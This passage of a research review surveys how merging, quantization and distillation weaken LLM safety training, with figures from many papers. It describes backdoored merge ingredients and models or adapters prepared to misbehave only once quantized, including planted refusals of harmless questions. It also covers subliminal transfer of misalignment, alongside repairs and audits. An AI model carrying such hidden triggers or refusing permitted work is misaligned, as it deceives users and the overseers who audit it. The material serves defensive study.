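Merges of models from different makers can also stay about as safe as the models they combine. Li, Zhang and colleagues merged pairs of public chat models as a comparison for their main experiment. On AdvBench, the two models in one Llama 2 pair gave harmful answers to 3.1% and 8.1% of requests, and the merged model did so for 1.9%. A Llama 3 pair went from 1.0% and 1.9% to 3.1% when merged. A Mistral pair with weaker safeguards went from 25.0% and 21.9% to 24.0%.

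In Li, Zhang and colleagues' main experiment, the tampered ingredient models gave harmful answers to about 23–26% of requests on their own and to 72–85% after merging. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) reports another tampered ingredient that had a perfect safety score on its own. Good results for every ingredient therefore don't show that the merged model is safe. Whoever publishes or deploys it has to test it directly, although even that test can miss a backdoor.

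Testing a merge with plain harmful requests can also miss its weakness to jailbreaks. Ma and colleagues found that the maths merges of Qwen and Llama looked equally safe on plain requests, but jailbreaks succeeded on 66–76% of requests to the Qwen merges and 22–24% of those to the Llama merges. Merging doesn't necessarily cause this weakness. A merge of Gemma 2 9B gave harmful answers to 2% of plain requests and 60% of jailbreaks, but the unmerged model had already failed on 64% of the jailbreaks.

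### Merging methods that protect refusals

Merging can also repair a model. *SafeMERGE* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) addresses the loss of refusals when someone trains an adapter on harmless data. It replaces only the parts of the adapter that seem to have drifted away from safety training.

The user first trains a second adapter on harmful requests paired with safe replies. For each layer, the method then estimates the effect of safety training as Safe LoRA does, by subtracting the weights of the model's unaligned version (usually the pretrained base) from those of its safety-trained version:

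V = W_aligned − W_unaligned

The method uses this difference to build a matrix C = VVᵀ/‖V‖, which emphasises the directions that safety training used most. It multiplies the task adapter's update ΔW by C and computes the cosine similarity between the result and the original update:

ρ = cos(ΔW, CΔW)

A low ρ means the update points mostly away from the safety directions. If ρ is below a chosen threshold τ, the method replaces that layer's update with αΔW + (1 − α)ΔW_safe, where ΔW_safe comes from the safety adapter and α sets the proportions. It leaves the other layers unchanged.

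Djuhera and colleagues tested four models they had fine-tuned on maths problems. The table gives the percentage of answers to DirectHarm, a set of harmful requests, that a classifier flagged as unsafe, and the percentage of maths problems solved.

| Model | Unsafe before fine-tuning | Unsafe after fine-tuning | Unsafe after SafeMERGE | Maths after fine-tuning | Maths after SafeMERGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
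| Llama 2 7B | 5.0 | 27.8 | 7.5 | 27.4 | 27.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.3 | 28.3 | 8.8 | 78.2 | 78.5 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 18.2 | 25.3 | 8.2 | 70.1 | 72.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 14.2 | 22.1 | 10.1 | 77.0 | 78.4 |

Three of the four models ended up safer than before fine-tuning, and none lost more than half a percentage point in maths. Results were similar after training on medical questions. Llama 2 remained somewhat less safe than its original version in both cases.

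Two other methods did better than SafeMERGE on either safety or accuracy, but much worse on the other. RESTA, which subtracts the changes found in an unsafe model, cut unsafe answers from the medical version of Llama 2 to 5.8%, against 8.1% with SafeMERGE. But the model's accuracy on medical questions was only 57%, compared with 72% with SafeMERGE and 55% before any medical training. With Safe LoRA, Qwen 2 solved slightly more maths problems than with SafeMERGE (74.4% against 72.9%), but its rate of unsafe answers was still 22.3%.

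SafeMERGE requires the user to train a safety adapter, though one adapter can serve several tasks, and to have both versions of the model, as Safe LoRA does. The user also has to tune the threshold. The best values were between 0.65 and 0.75, depending on the model. Raising the threshold makes the method blend more layers, which improves safety but eventually hurts performance on the task. The blending needs no training and runs on an ordinary processor. Djuhera and colleagues tested only direct harmful requests, so their results don't establish whether the repaired models resist jailbreaks.

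Other researchers have applied similar ideas to merging whole models. Hammoud and colleagues proposed generating safety examples and using them to choose the mixing weights. This must be repeated for each merge. In *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues found that simply mixing the changes from specialist training with those from safety training made specialist models safer while keeping them useful.

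*ReasonAny* (2026) describes a way to merge reasoning ability into other models. Adding reasoning to a safety-trained Qwen model with this method gave a harm score of 1.19 (lower is better), practically the same as the safety-trained model's 1.18. Ordinary merging gave 2.31, and LED-Merging, an earlier method designed to reduce conflicts between safety and usefulness, gave 2.41. A merging method designed to protect safety may therefore not do so for every combination of models.

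Ma and colleagues designed SubSafe-Merge to remove the harmful part of an ingredient before merging it. The method compares the base model with a copy whose refusals have been removed, then subtracts from each ingredient whatever lies along the directions in which the two models differ. When an ingredient lacked refusals, an ordinary merge raised the share of harmful answers in Qwen from 20% to 46%, while SubSafe-Merge brought it down to 18% with no loss in maths. SafeMERGE did equally well in a direct comparison.

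The success depended on the ingredient, because the researchers had estimated the directions from the same kind of refusal removal that they were trying to undo. When they merged in a model that had lost its refusals through further training instead, harmful answers rose to 47%, and SubSafe-Merge reduced them only to 45%. This model answered 63% of harmful requests on its own, but the method's measure for spotting dangerous ingredients gave it about the same low score as a harmless maths adapter. Testing the model directly with harmful requests would have revealed the problem, and Ma and colleagues say that such tests are more sensitive than their measure.

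### What a recipe records

Many people make merges with MergeKit, a toolkit that Song and Zheng credit with making merging accessible to people without deep expertise. A MergeKit recipe is a short text file that lists the ingredient models, the merging method and usually the base model. It also gives the mixing weights and any settings the method needs, such as the share of each model's changes from the base to keep. It can specify the merged model's tokenizer, which matters when the ingredients have different ones.

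The recipe leaves out most of what determines whether the merged model refuses harmful requests. It doesn't record what data the ingredients were trained on, how much that training changed them, or how the ingredients or the merge performed in safety tests. If an ingredient is itself a merge, the reader has to find its recipe too. Model names can also be ambiguous unless the recipe specifies an exact version, because the owner of a hub page can replace the files.

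The method named in a merge recipe can be slightly misleading. Choudhary and colleagues used SLERP in MergeKit, but the models they merged were so similar that the result was practically the same as plain averaging.

Merge recipes are easier for other people to check than descriptions of fine-tuning. Anyone with the same ingredient files can rerun the recipe and compare the result with the published weights, though methods such as DARE also require the random seed. A match confirms that the publisher described the merge correctly, but not that the model is safe. This check complements a hub's lineage records, which usually rely on what publishers declare.

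So far, hostile merging has been shown only in experiments. Li, Zhang and colleagues made their tampered ingredient models themselves and report no case of anyone publishing one to sabotage other people's merges. Safeguards can also be lost by accident, when someone merging models overlooks that an ingredient lacks refusals. The recipe would list that ingredient, but a user would have to look it up to learn that it lacks them.

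## Calibration sets and quantization

People usually quantize a model after any fine-tuning or merging, so quantization can weaken refusals that those steps left intact. Quantizing a model with 7 billion weights from 16 bits per weight to 4 shrinks it from 14 GB to 3.5 GB, which fits on an ordinary laptop.

### Rounding to a grid

A quantized file stores each weight as a small whole number. The compression program picks a scale s for a group of weights, divides each weight w by s and rounds the result:

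q = round(w/s)

When the model runs, the program multiplies q by s to get an approximate weight back. At 4 bits, q has 16 possible values, from −8 to 7. In this example the largest weight, 0.70, becomes 7, so s is 0.1.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.70 | −0.34 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Divided by s | 7.0 | −3.4 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| Stored number q | 7 | −3 | 1 | 0 |
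| Weight in use | 0.70 | −0.30 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Error | 0 | +0.04 | −0.01 | −0.04 |

No error here can exceed half of s, or 0.05. One very large weight makes the grid coarser for the whole group. If the first weight were 7.0, s would be 1 and the other three weights would round to zero.

How much an error matters depends on the text the model is processing. A layer multiplies each weight by an input derived from that text and adds the results. Suppose ordinary text produces the inputs 1, 2, 1 and 0. The original weights then give 0.13 and the rounded ones 0.20. If a dangerous request produces the inputs 1, 0, 1 and 5, rounding lowers the output from 1.01 to 0.80, mostly because the fourth weight has become zero. If later layers need a high value from this output to start a refusal, the model might answer the request.

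### How calibration texts steer the rounding

AWQ and GPTQ, two common compression methods, first run the model on the calibration set and record the inputs that reach each layer. They then try to keep each layer's output on those inputs close to the original. Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, give the usual measure of error, which for methods that round only the weights is

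E = ‖WX − Q(W)X‖²

where W holds the original weights, Q(W) the rounded ones and X the recorded inputs.

AWQ gives more precision to weights that are multiplied by large inputs, by enlarging them before rounding and shrinking the inputs to match. In the example, the second weight, −0.34, is multiplied by the largest input on ordinary text. Doubled to −0.68, it rounds to −0.70, which is equivalent to −0.35 because the input is halved. This is closer to the original than the earlier −0.30, and it reduces the output error on ordinary text from 0.07 to 0.03. GPTQ rounds the weights in sequence and adjusts the ones it has not yet rounded to make up for the errors so far.

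AWQ's correction does nothing for the dangerous request, whose second input is zero. The output is still 0.80 instead of 1.01, because nothing in the ordinary text led AWQ to protect the fourth weight. The same thing can happen in a real model, where refusals depend on far more than one weight. Wee and colleagues calibrated with 128 samples from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Such texts help preserve general text quality, but few resemble a request for help with a crime.

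Adding dangerous requests to the calibration set might not be enough to preserve a model's safeguards. Wee and colleagues argue that the usual error measures treat every possible next token alike, while safety training changes the probabilities of relatively few. The choice of texts may also matter less than it once did. Davide Paglieri and colleagues reported in 2024 that calibration sets affect newer models less, though they studied general performance, not refusals.

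### What Q-resafe measured

*Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests four methods of compressing Llama 2 7B Chat and Gemma 7B Instruct to 8 and 4 bits. AWQ rescales and rounds the weights without training. AQLM compresses the model and then fine-tunes it. LLM-QAT trains all the weights with the rounding already in place, and QLoRA trains a LoRA adapter on a quantized base.

The researchers tried three kinds of dataset with the three methods that involve training. The harmful set paired dangerous requests with answers that complied. The indirectly harmful set contained nothing toxic, but its examples taught the model to obey every instruction. The benign set came from UltraChat, a collection of ordinary conversations. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded against each 4-bit model. The original models' rates were 0.3% for Llama and 9.2% for Gemma. The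 "uncompressed" rows are for models trained on the same examples but not quantized.

| | Benign set | Indirectly harmful set | Harmful set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, uncompressed | not reported | 68.2 | 50.0 |
| Llama 2, AQLM | 18.5 | 75.5 | 77.4 |
| Llama 2, LLM-QAT | 16.9 | 82.9 | 71.2 |
| Llama 2, QLoRA | 42.3 | 83.4 | 85.3 |
| Llama 2, repaired | 1.8 | 13.6 | 13.5 |
| Gemma, uncompressed | not reported | 59.1 | 42.3 |
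| Gemma, AQLM | 25.3 | 69.9 | 55.4 |
| Gemma, LLM-QAT | 20.7 | 68.4 | 52.9 |
| Gemma, QLoRA | 39.4 | 68.6 | 61.3 |
| Gemma, repaired | 10.1 | 14.7 | 10.4 |

For the two harmful sets, training caused most of the damage. Uncompressed Llama failed on half of the requests after training on the harmful set, and compression added 7 to 35 percentage points to the failure rate across the two models and two sets.

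The benign set has no uncompressed model for comparison, so the effects of training and rounding are hard to separate. The 8-bit Llama models did almost as badly as the 4-bit ones, at 15–42%, even though an 8-bit grid has 256 values instead of 16. This suggests that training on UltraChat caused much of the harm, as in the earlier findings on harmless fine-tuning data. Rounding clearly matters too at very low precision, since the rate for Llama at 2 bits reached 40% with AQLM and 82% with QLoRA.

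AWQ was tested differently, by varying the sampling settings (how randomly the model picks its next word) to find ones that produce harmful answers. In this test, Llama's rate of harmful answers rose from 25.1% uncompressed to 42.4% at 4 bits, and Gemma's rose from 10.4% to 17.9%. Chen and colleagues compare Llama's 42.4% with the original model's 0.3%, but compression accounts for only about 17 points of that difference.

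Chen and colleagues class AWQ as needing no dataset, presumably because it doesn't train on one, but AWQ does use calibration texts to measure inputs. They did not vary those texts, and they did not test GPTQ in this comparison. Their results are therefore strong evidence about harmful training data used during compression, but only weakly support conclusions about a poor choice of calibration texts for AWQ or GPTQ.

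### The Q-resafe repair

The repair starts by giving the same prompts to the original model and the quantized one. It treats the original's answer as the better of each pair and trains the quantized model with DPO (direct preference optimization), a method that learns from such pairs. For a prompt x, with the original's answer y₊ and the quantized model's answer y₋, the loss is

L = −log σ(β log[π(y₊|x)/π₀(y₊|x)] − β log[π(y₋|x)/π₀(y₋|x)])

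Here π₀ is the probability of an answer under the quantized model before the repair, and π is its probability now. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the preference counts. The loss falls as the model becomes more likely to give the original model's answer and less likely to give its own earlier one.

To preserve general ability, Q-resafe updates only the weights that seem most important for safety. It scores each weight by multiplying it by how fast the model's error changes with it, and rescores the weights during training. Chen and colleagues justify this by saying that a model's abilities depend on a small fraction of its weights, but their default setting updates 60% of the weights. On Llama, the rate was 13.9% when they updated only 20%, 1.8% at the default and 1.6% when they updated all of them.

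Q-resafe's main advantage over ordinary DPO is that it needs less compute. On the LLM-QAT version of Llama, Q-resafe took 1.2 GPU-hours and DPO took 9.6, with nearly identical results (1.6% and 1.5%). For AWQ, the researchers skipped the training and kept the important weights at 16 bits, which brought the rate down from 42.4% to 25.0%, level with the uncompressed model. This uses more memory than compressing every weight. The repair also needs a well-behaved model to learn from, either the original or a substitute.

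### Good quality scores with weaker refusals

Publishers often judge a compressed model by its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text. Wee and colleagues compared perplexity with accuracy on SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about safety, after compressing both weights and layer inputs to 4 bits. These are their results for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Version | Perplexity | SafetyBench accuracy (%) |
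|---|---|---|
| Pretrained base, uncompressed | 6.14 | 50.3 |
| Instruction-tuned, uncompressed | 7.23 | 62.6 |
| DuQuant | 9.22 | 51.6 |
| QuaRot | 8.81 | 54.8 |
| SpinQuant | 8.57 | 54.9 |
| OSTQuant | 8.29 | 57.5 |
| CAQ, the researchers' method | 8.41 | 60.1 |

Wee and colleagues conclude that a quantized model's perplexity does not indicate its safety. The table supports a weaker claim, that good perplexity doesn't establish that the safety training survived. Among the four existing methods, lower perplexity always went with higher safety. But the pretrained base model has the best perplexity and the worst safety score, and CAQ is safer than OSTQuant despite slightly worse perplexity. SafetyBench measures whether a model recognises the safe answer, which is different from refusing a dangerous request.

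Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested refusals directly. The study covers 51 versions of six models with up to about 7 billion parameters, including GGUF files at several levels of precision and 11 AWQ and GPTQ models at 4 bits. In nine versions, refusals of harmful requests fell by at least 10 points from the baseline while the quality score improved or stayed within 2 points of it. Seven of the nine were AWQ or GPTQ models. In the worst case, a GPTQ version of Llama 3.2 1B, the refusal rate fell by 68 points while BERTScore, which compares answers with reference texts, rose by 8.

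The GGUF files did much better. Versions at 5 bits or more changed refusals by less than 3 points, and none of the six 4-bit versions met the definition, though Kadadekar rejected one of them on other safety grounds or cross-checks. The standard GGUF formats can work without a calibration set, so using one evidently doesn't guarantee safer compression. The comparison isn't quite equal, because the 4-bit GGUF format uses somewhat more than 4 bits per weight on average.

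When a second AI judge relabelled 11,470 answers, the classification of every dangerous version stayed the same. Kadadekar made the AWQ and GPTQ models and did not compare calibration sets, so a better set might have preserved more refusals. Junyuan Hong and colleagues (2024) had earlier found that 4-bit quantization largely preserves trustworthiness, which suggests that the damage varies a good deal with the model and method.

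Kadadekar also looked for a warning sign that was easier to measure than running a full safety test. Measurements of the models' internals did not help. For example, the refusal direction stayed almost unchanged in every compressed version, including those that had stopped refusing. The wording of refusals was more useful, because models that refused less also tended to open their refusals in more varied ways. A score based on such features flagged all nine dangerous versions and one borderline case, and rated 23 of the 45 compressed versions as low risk. Kadadekar set the threshold using these same versions, so it needs recalibration before use elsewhere.

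### Three risks with different culprits

A poorly chosen calibration set can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards, even if the model's developer and the person compressing it are both honest. Someone could also tamper with a public dataset in the hope that an honest publisher will use it for calibration.

An attacker who performs the compression doesn't need a bad calibration dataset, because they write the final weights. *LLMQuA* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which an attack during compression reduced models' accuracy at content moderation by up to 67.91% and made them refuse more than 90% of targeted harmless questions. Inspecting the developer's original model can't reveal such tampering, because the original is unchanged.

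An attacker can also prepare a model to misbehave once an honest user quantizes it. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) showed this for GGUF, where conversion increased the rate of insecure code by 88.7 percentage points. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) showed the same danger in adapters, which behaved normally on a full-precision base but gave the attacker's chosen answer in 48–100% of targeted cases after the base was quantized. The user may have had good reason to trust the base model, the quantization program and the calibration set.

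### Safety-aware calibration

CAQ, the method in the last row of the perplexity table, changes what the compression program tries to preserve. It builds on methods that reshape the weights before rounding:

WX = (WT)(T⁻¹X)

The matrix T and its inverse cancel out, so the full-precision output stays the same, but WT may be easier to round than W. CAQ chooses T by comparing the quantized model's next-token probabilities with those of two references, the instruction-tuned model and its pretrained base. One part of the loss pulls the quantized model towards the instruction-tuned model on that model's 500 most likely tokens. The other part pushes it away from the base model on the 500 tokens where the two references differ most, since safety training probably had its largest effect there.

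CAQ needed no dangerous requests in its calibration data. It used the same 128 WikiText-2 samples as the other methods, so the gain came from the change of target. Optimizing Llama 2 7B took about 26 minutes on one data-centre GPU, compared with 22 for OSTQuant, and the finished model runs no slower.

CAQ improved SafetyBench accuracy over OSTQuant by 2.6 points for Llama 3.1, but by only 0.8 for Llama 2 and 0.3 for Qwen2. It also requires the pretrained base model, as does Safe LoRA, a method for repairing adapters. The difference between the two reference models includes everything learned in instruction tuning, so CAQ can't isolate the changes related to safety.

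### Realignment during quantization

In *Q-realign*, Tan, Song and colleagues (2026) use compression to repair a model that has lost refusals through fine-tuning. They found that a safety-trained model's internal activity differs clearly between harmless and harmful prompts, and that fine-tuning blurs the difference.

The method first trains a simple classifier for each layer of the original safety-trained model to distinguish its activity on harmful prompts from its activity on harmless ones. It then adjusts the scaling and clipping used in quantization. For harmless prompts, it keeps each layer's output close to the fine-tuned model's to preserve what the model learned. For harmful prompts, it pushes the activity towards the side of the boundary that the classifier labels harmful, where the original model would have refused.

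Tan and colleagues tested Q-realign on models fine-tuned on everyday instructions with some harmful examples mixed in. It lowered the harmful score, their measure of unsafe answers, from 44.2 to 8.7 for Llama 2 7B, from 67.1 to 4.0 for Gemma 2 9B and from 60.4 to 5.8 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Accuracy on general knowledge fell by 0.5 to 2.3 points. Across several mixtures of training data for Llama 2, the harmful score averaged 7.6 with Q-realign and 30.5 with Safe LoRA.

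The repair takes about 40 minutes for a 7B model on a single consumer graphics card. These results are for 8-bit compression, which loses less precision than the 4-bit formats many home users choose, and for models of up to 9 billion parameters. The method requires the original safety-trained model and a collection of harmful prompts. It was designed to repair damage from fine-tuning, so the results don't show how well it would reverse losses caused by the compression itself.

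### Repairing models prepared to misbehave

The repairs for models that misbehave only after compression rely on having the full-precision version, which still behaves well. QVec, from Yang, Tsai and Yu (2026), in *Quantization as a Malicious Task*, calculates how rounding changes the weights, moves the original weights a little way in the opposite direction and then compresses them again:

δ = Q(W) − W

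W′ = W − αδ

With α at 0.3, the fourth weight in the earlier example moves from 0.04 to 0.052 and now rounds to 0.10 instead of zero. The second moves from −0.34 to −0.352 and rounds to −0.40. The first and third round as before. QVec therefore changes the rounding of weights near the midpoint between two grid values. This can disrupt a planted behaviour that depends on precise rounding, but it also makes the rounding less accurate.

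ReQOR, from Seo, Park and Park (2026), in *ReQOR*, corrects the outputs of the model's components. It feeds the same input to the full-precision and quantized versions of each component and records the difference:

c(x) = f_full(x) − f_quantized(x)

The program uses 50 harmless prompts to find the directions in which the quantized output differs most from the full-precision output, then restores the full-precision output along them. The correction has the same form as a LoRA adapter, but the program calculates it without training. A compact version keeps 32 directions per component, and the full version keeps every direction observed.

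Seo and colleagues compared ReQOR with QVec, with QuantGuard, which optimizes which way each weight rounds, and with FlipGuard, which alters the weights with large rounding errors. The first column of results shows the highest rate of harmful answers in tests of four models against three related attacks, averaged over three compression formats. The second shows the change in accuracy on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, relative to the unrepaired compressed model. The last shows the success rate of an attack built in a different way.

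| Repair | Highest rate of harmful answers (%) | Change in MMLU (points) | Success of the different attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.7 | 0 | 68.2 |
| QVec | 6.2 | −11.4 to −4.9 | 65.6 |
| QuantGuard | 63.0 | −0.3 to +1.4 | 69.4 |
| FlipGuard | 30.7 | −2.9 to −0.4 | not reported |
| ReQOR, compact | 9.8 | +0.5 to +2.3 | 6.9 |
| ReQOR, full | 4.4 | +0.9 to +3.2 | 0.3 |

The comparison may be somewhat unfair to QVec, because Seo and colleagues used one value of α throughout, whereas Yang and colleagues search for a suitable value for each model. QuantGuard's figure comes from a single bad case, and QuantGuard kept harmful answers below 4% in all the others. ReQOR's full version increased the average size of the compressed models from 2.81 to 4.90 GiB, which loses much of the space saved by compression, but the compact version needed only 2.90 GiB.

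ReQOR did less well against planted refusals of harmless questions. In one small Qwen model, the full version still left a refusal rate of 11% on such questions. Seo and colleagues did not test attacks designed to get around ReQOR. ReQOR uses the full-precision model as its standard of good behaviour, so it can't restore refusals that the full-precision model lacks.

These repairs are for people who compress a model themselves, because someone who downloads only a finished GGUF file has no full-precision weights to compare it with. Yang and colleagues also say that QVec doesn't apply when the attacker supplies the compression program, so it can't be used against attacks like the one in *LLMQuA*.

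### Which version an audit must test

An audit has to test the compressed model that people will run, with the same format, precision and adapter. Kadadekar's results show that good quality scores can't replace this test, and the prepared models and adapters show that a clean result at full precision can't either. The sampling settings should also match, since changing them alone made uncompressed Llama 2 fail on a quarter of harmful requests.

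Testing the full-precision model as well helps identify the cause of a problem. Li, Zhu and colleagues propose a paired audit that runs an adapter on both the full-precision base and the compressed base chosen for deployment, then looks for new mistakes. It caught the attacked adapters in 99–100% of trials and rejected harmless ones in at most 4%. The trials used repeated batches of test questions on just one attacked and one harmless adapter for each of three tasks, so they don't show how the audit would perform on a varied collection of adapters from a hub. The tasks also had short correct answers, such as "safe" or "unsafe", which makes mistakes easier to recognise than in open conversation.

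The owner needs to repeat the audit after changing the compression method or its settings. If the audit finds a problem, further training on the compressed base may fix it. Li, Zhu and colleagues used at most 256 trusted examples per task to reduce the average attack success rate from 75–99% to 0–6%.

Testing small models takes little compute. Running Kadadekar's safety tests and the main AI judge on 51 versions took about 50 GPU-hours, or roughly one per version. A publisher who offers a small model at eight levels of precision could therefore test all eight in a day.

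### Evidence from public hubs

None of these studies documents a case outside the laboratory of hostile compression or of a model prepared to misbehave after compression. The researchers made the attacked models themselves and did not survey hubs, so the studies do not show whether such files are already in circulation.

Accidental loss of safeguards is more likely than deliberate tampering to have reached ordinary users, because it needs no attacker and occurs with popular compression methods. But Kadadekar and, separately, Chen and colleagues measured it in models they had compressed themselves. Showing that it has reached users would require testing published compressed models against the originals.

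Publishers decide whether to disclose their calibration data. Some name the dataset in the model's description, but none of these studies counts how many do. Disclosure would let others look for harmful or unsuitable texts and try to reproduce the compression. They would still learn little about whether the compressed model refuses harmful requests as the original did, since OSTQuant and CAQ used the same Wikipedia samples and differed in safety.

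## Distillation data

Users of a finished model rarely see its distillation data or calibration set. The distillation data have far more influence because they teach the model what to write. They consist of outputs from a teacher model, which is usually larger than the student that learns from them. Developers use distillation to get much of the teacher's ability in a model that costs less to run.

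Distillation data can weaken safeguards in three ways. The data may contain no refusals, so the student model never learns to refuse or forgets how. They may contain harmful answers, which the student learns to imitate. Or they may look harmless but still pass on an unwanted trait of the teacher model.

### How a student learns from a teacher

A language model writes one token at a time, giving every possible next token a probability at each step. Suppose a teacher model, asked to name its favourite bird, gives "owl" a probability of 0.6, "robin" 0.3 and "eagle" 0.1. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of training a student model on such a teacher.

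In supervised fine-tuning, the teacher writes answers and the student learns to make each of their tokens more likely. With π_S for the student's probability of a token given the text before it, the loss is

L = −Σᵢ log π_S(xᵢ)

If the teacher happened to write "owl", that answer shows the student nothing about how likely "robin" was.

In off-policy distillation, the teacher also writes the answers, but the student has to match all of the teacher's probabilities, π_T:

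L = Σᵢ Σᵥ π_T(v) log[π_T(v)/π_S(v)]

Here v runs over every token in the vocabulary, so the student learns the figures for "robin" and "eagle" too.

In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answers and the teacher only scores them:

L = Σᵢ [log π_S(xᵢ) − log π_T(xᵢ)]

If the student wrote "robin" with a probability of 0.5, that token adds log(0.5/0.3), or about 0.51, to the loss, and training makes "robin" less likely.

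Someone who downloads a dataset of plain text from a hub can use only supervised fine-tuning, because the other two methods need the teacher's probabilities.

### Missing refusals and harmful answers

DeepSeek distilled its reasoning model R1 into several smaller Qwen and Llama models. According to *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), DeepSeek fine-tuned each base model on about 800,000 samples curated with R1 and did no reinforcement learning afterwards. The developers of Qwen and Llama had separately trained their own chat models from the same bases, and Llama's training included learning from human feedback. DeepSeek's distilled models did not go through that training, so they had to learn most of their refusals from the 800,000 samples.

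A student that starts as a safety-trained chat model can lose its refusals when distilled on harmless data, much as it can in other fine-tuning. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that distillation on harmless tasks made students from several model families better at the tasks but more willing to comply with harmful requests. The prompt template used in training could worsen this effect. The experiments covered only general instructions and LoRA training, so the effect may differ for maths or code, or when training updates all of the student's weights.

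Adding a teacher's safe answers doesn't reliably make students safer. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) describes students that were trained on answers from OpenAI's o1-mini to resist jailbreaks in several languages, but became less safe. Two suggested explanations are that distillation magnified small flaws in the teacher, which failed on 3.1% of jailbreaks, and that the students forgot part of their earlier safety training.

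Even a dataset made for safety research can weaken a model's refusals. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) gave four distilled students further training on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public collection meant for safety training. After supervised fine-tuning, the students complied with 60–65% of HarmBench's harmful requests, up from 7–21%. Training with DPO brought the rate down to 0.5–7% on matched prompts. A dataset's subject is therefore a poor guide to its effect on refusals, which depends on the answers and on how the developer uses them.

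### Refusal rates of public distilled models

Several public distilled models answer a large share of harmful requests, but measurements of that share differ. *OpenThoughts* (2025) tested one of DeepSeek's students and the OpenThinker models, which were trained on an open collection of reasoning data. *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026) and *COSMO-RL* (2025) tested DeepSeek's students before applying the safety training that each paper introduces. The table gives the percentage of requests that succeeded on two collections of harmful requests, HarmBench and StrongREJECT.

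| Model | Measured in | HarmBench | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | *OpenThoughts* | 30.5 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* | 79.8 | 67.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | *COSMO-RL* | 21.8 | 62.0 |
| OpenThinker-7B | *OpenThoughts* | 36.8 | – |
| OpenThinker3-7B | *OpenThoughts* | 55.5 | – |

The first two rows describe the same model. The tests may have used different classifiers or sampling settings, or treated the model's written-out reasoning differently, so only figures from the same source can be reliably compared. Within a single source, the newer OpenThinker3 is clearly less safe than OpenThinker, and *OpenThoughts* recommends adding safety data to future versions.

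It is hard to tell how much of this comes from the teacher. *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) gives DeepSeek-R1-0528 a score of 30.0% on 120 harmful requests and 39.6% on 96 jailbreaks. This is a later version of R1 than the one that taught these students. The teacher's safeguards were evidently weak, but these requests differ from those in the table. For ordinary chat models, the nearest figure is the 20% that Ma and colleagues measured on HarmBench for Qwen 2.5 7B before merging, also from a different set-up. A fair comparison would put the same requests to the teacher, the student and a chat model made from the student's base, and score all the answers the same way.

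Safety training after distillation can restore refusals. *COSMO-RL* cut the 70B student's rates to 0.5% on HarmBench and 0.2% on StrongREJECT. Two of the student's five reported capability scores fell by about a point, and the other three rose by 7 to 9 points. Smaller models are harder to repair. *ThinkSafe* (2026) has the student write its own safety examples. In DeepSeek's 1.5B student, this lowered the average of the rates of harmful answers and needless refusals only from 50.2% to 42.2%.

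Researchers disagree about whether the student model or a stronger teacher should write the safety examples. *ThinkSafe*, which uses examples written by the student, preserved more reasoning ability on DeepSeek's 8B student than the rival method STAR-1 (67.6% against 64.5%), but STAR-1 had the better safety average (13.6% against 19.1%, where lower is better). *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* found that student-written examples gave little protection and that strong teachers did better on both safety and usefulness.

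### Subliminal learning

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a trait of its teacher from data unrelated to that trait. *Nature* published the work in April 2026. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) recount in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* that the researchers instructed a teacher to favour an animal, such as the owl, and had it write texts, such as number sequences, that did not mention the animal. Students fine-tuned on the numbers came to prefer owls too. Students also became misaligned after training on numbers, code or written-out reasoning from a misaligned teacher, even when the data had been filtered.

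The main limit is that the trait passes reliably only when teacher and student have the same base model, or nearly the same one. A Qwen student trained on numbers generated by a Llama teacher with a preference for owls would probably not acquire that preference.

Cloud and colleagues explain this with a theorem about a single training step. If someone makes the teacher by slightly changing the weights of the model the student starts from, the two models' outputs differ only because of that change. Training adjusts the student's weights to shrink this difference, which moves them in the direction of the same change, whatever the input is about.

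For a simple squared error, the argument takes one line. Let J describe how the model's output responds to small changes in its weights. The two outputs differ by about JΔ, and the student's step is proportional to JᵀJΔ. The overlap between that step and the teacher's change is

Δ · JᵀJΔ = ‖JΔ‖²

A square can't be negative, so a small enough step never moves the student further from the teacher, and it moves the student closer whenever JΔ isn't zero.

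A model with two weights shows the effect. It multiplies each of its two inputs by a weight and adds the results. The student's weights are 1 and 1, and the teacher's are 1.2 and 1.1. For the inputs 1 and 2, the student outputs 3 and the teacher 3.4. A small training step towards 3.4 raises each of the student's weights in proportion to its input, say to 1.04 and 1.08. Both are now closer to the teacher's weights, even if the teacher's first weight was changed for an unrelated purpose.

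The argument doesn't apply to a student built on a different base model from the teacher's. Separately trained models use their weights in unrelated ways, which is also why averaging them fails. The student can therefore match the teacher's output without similar changes to its weights.

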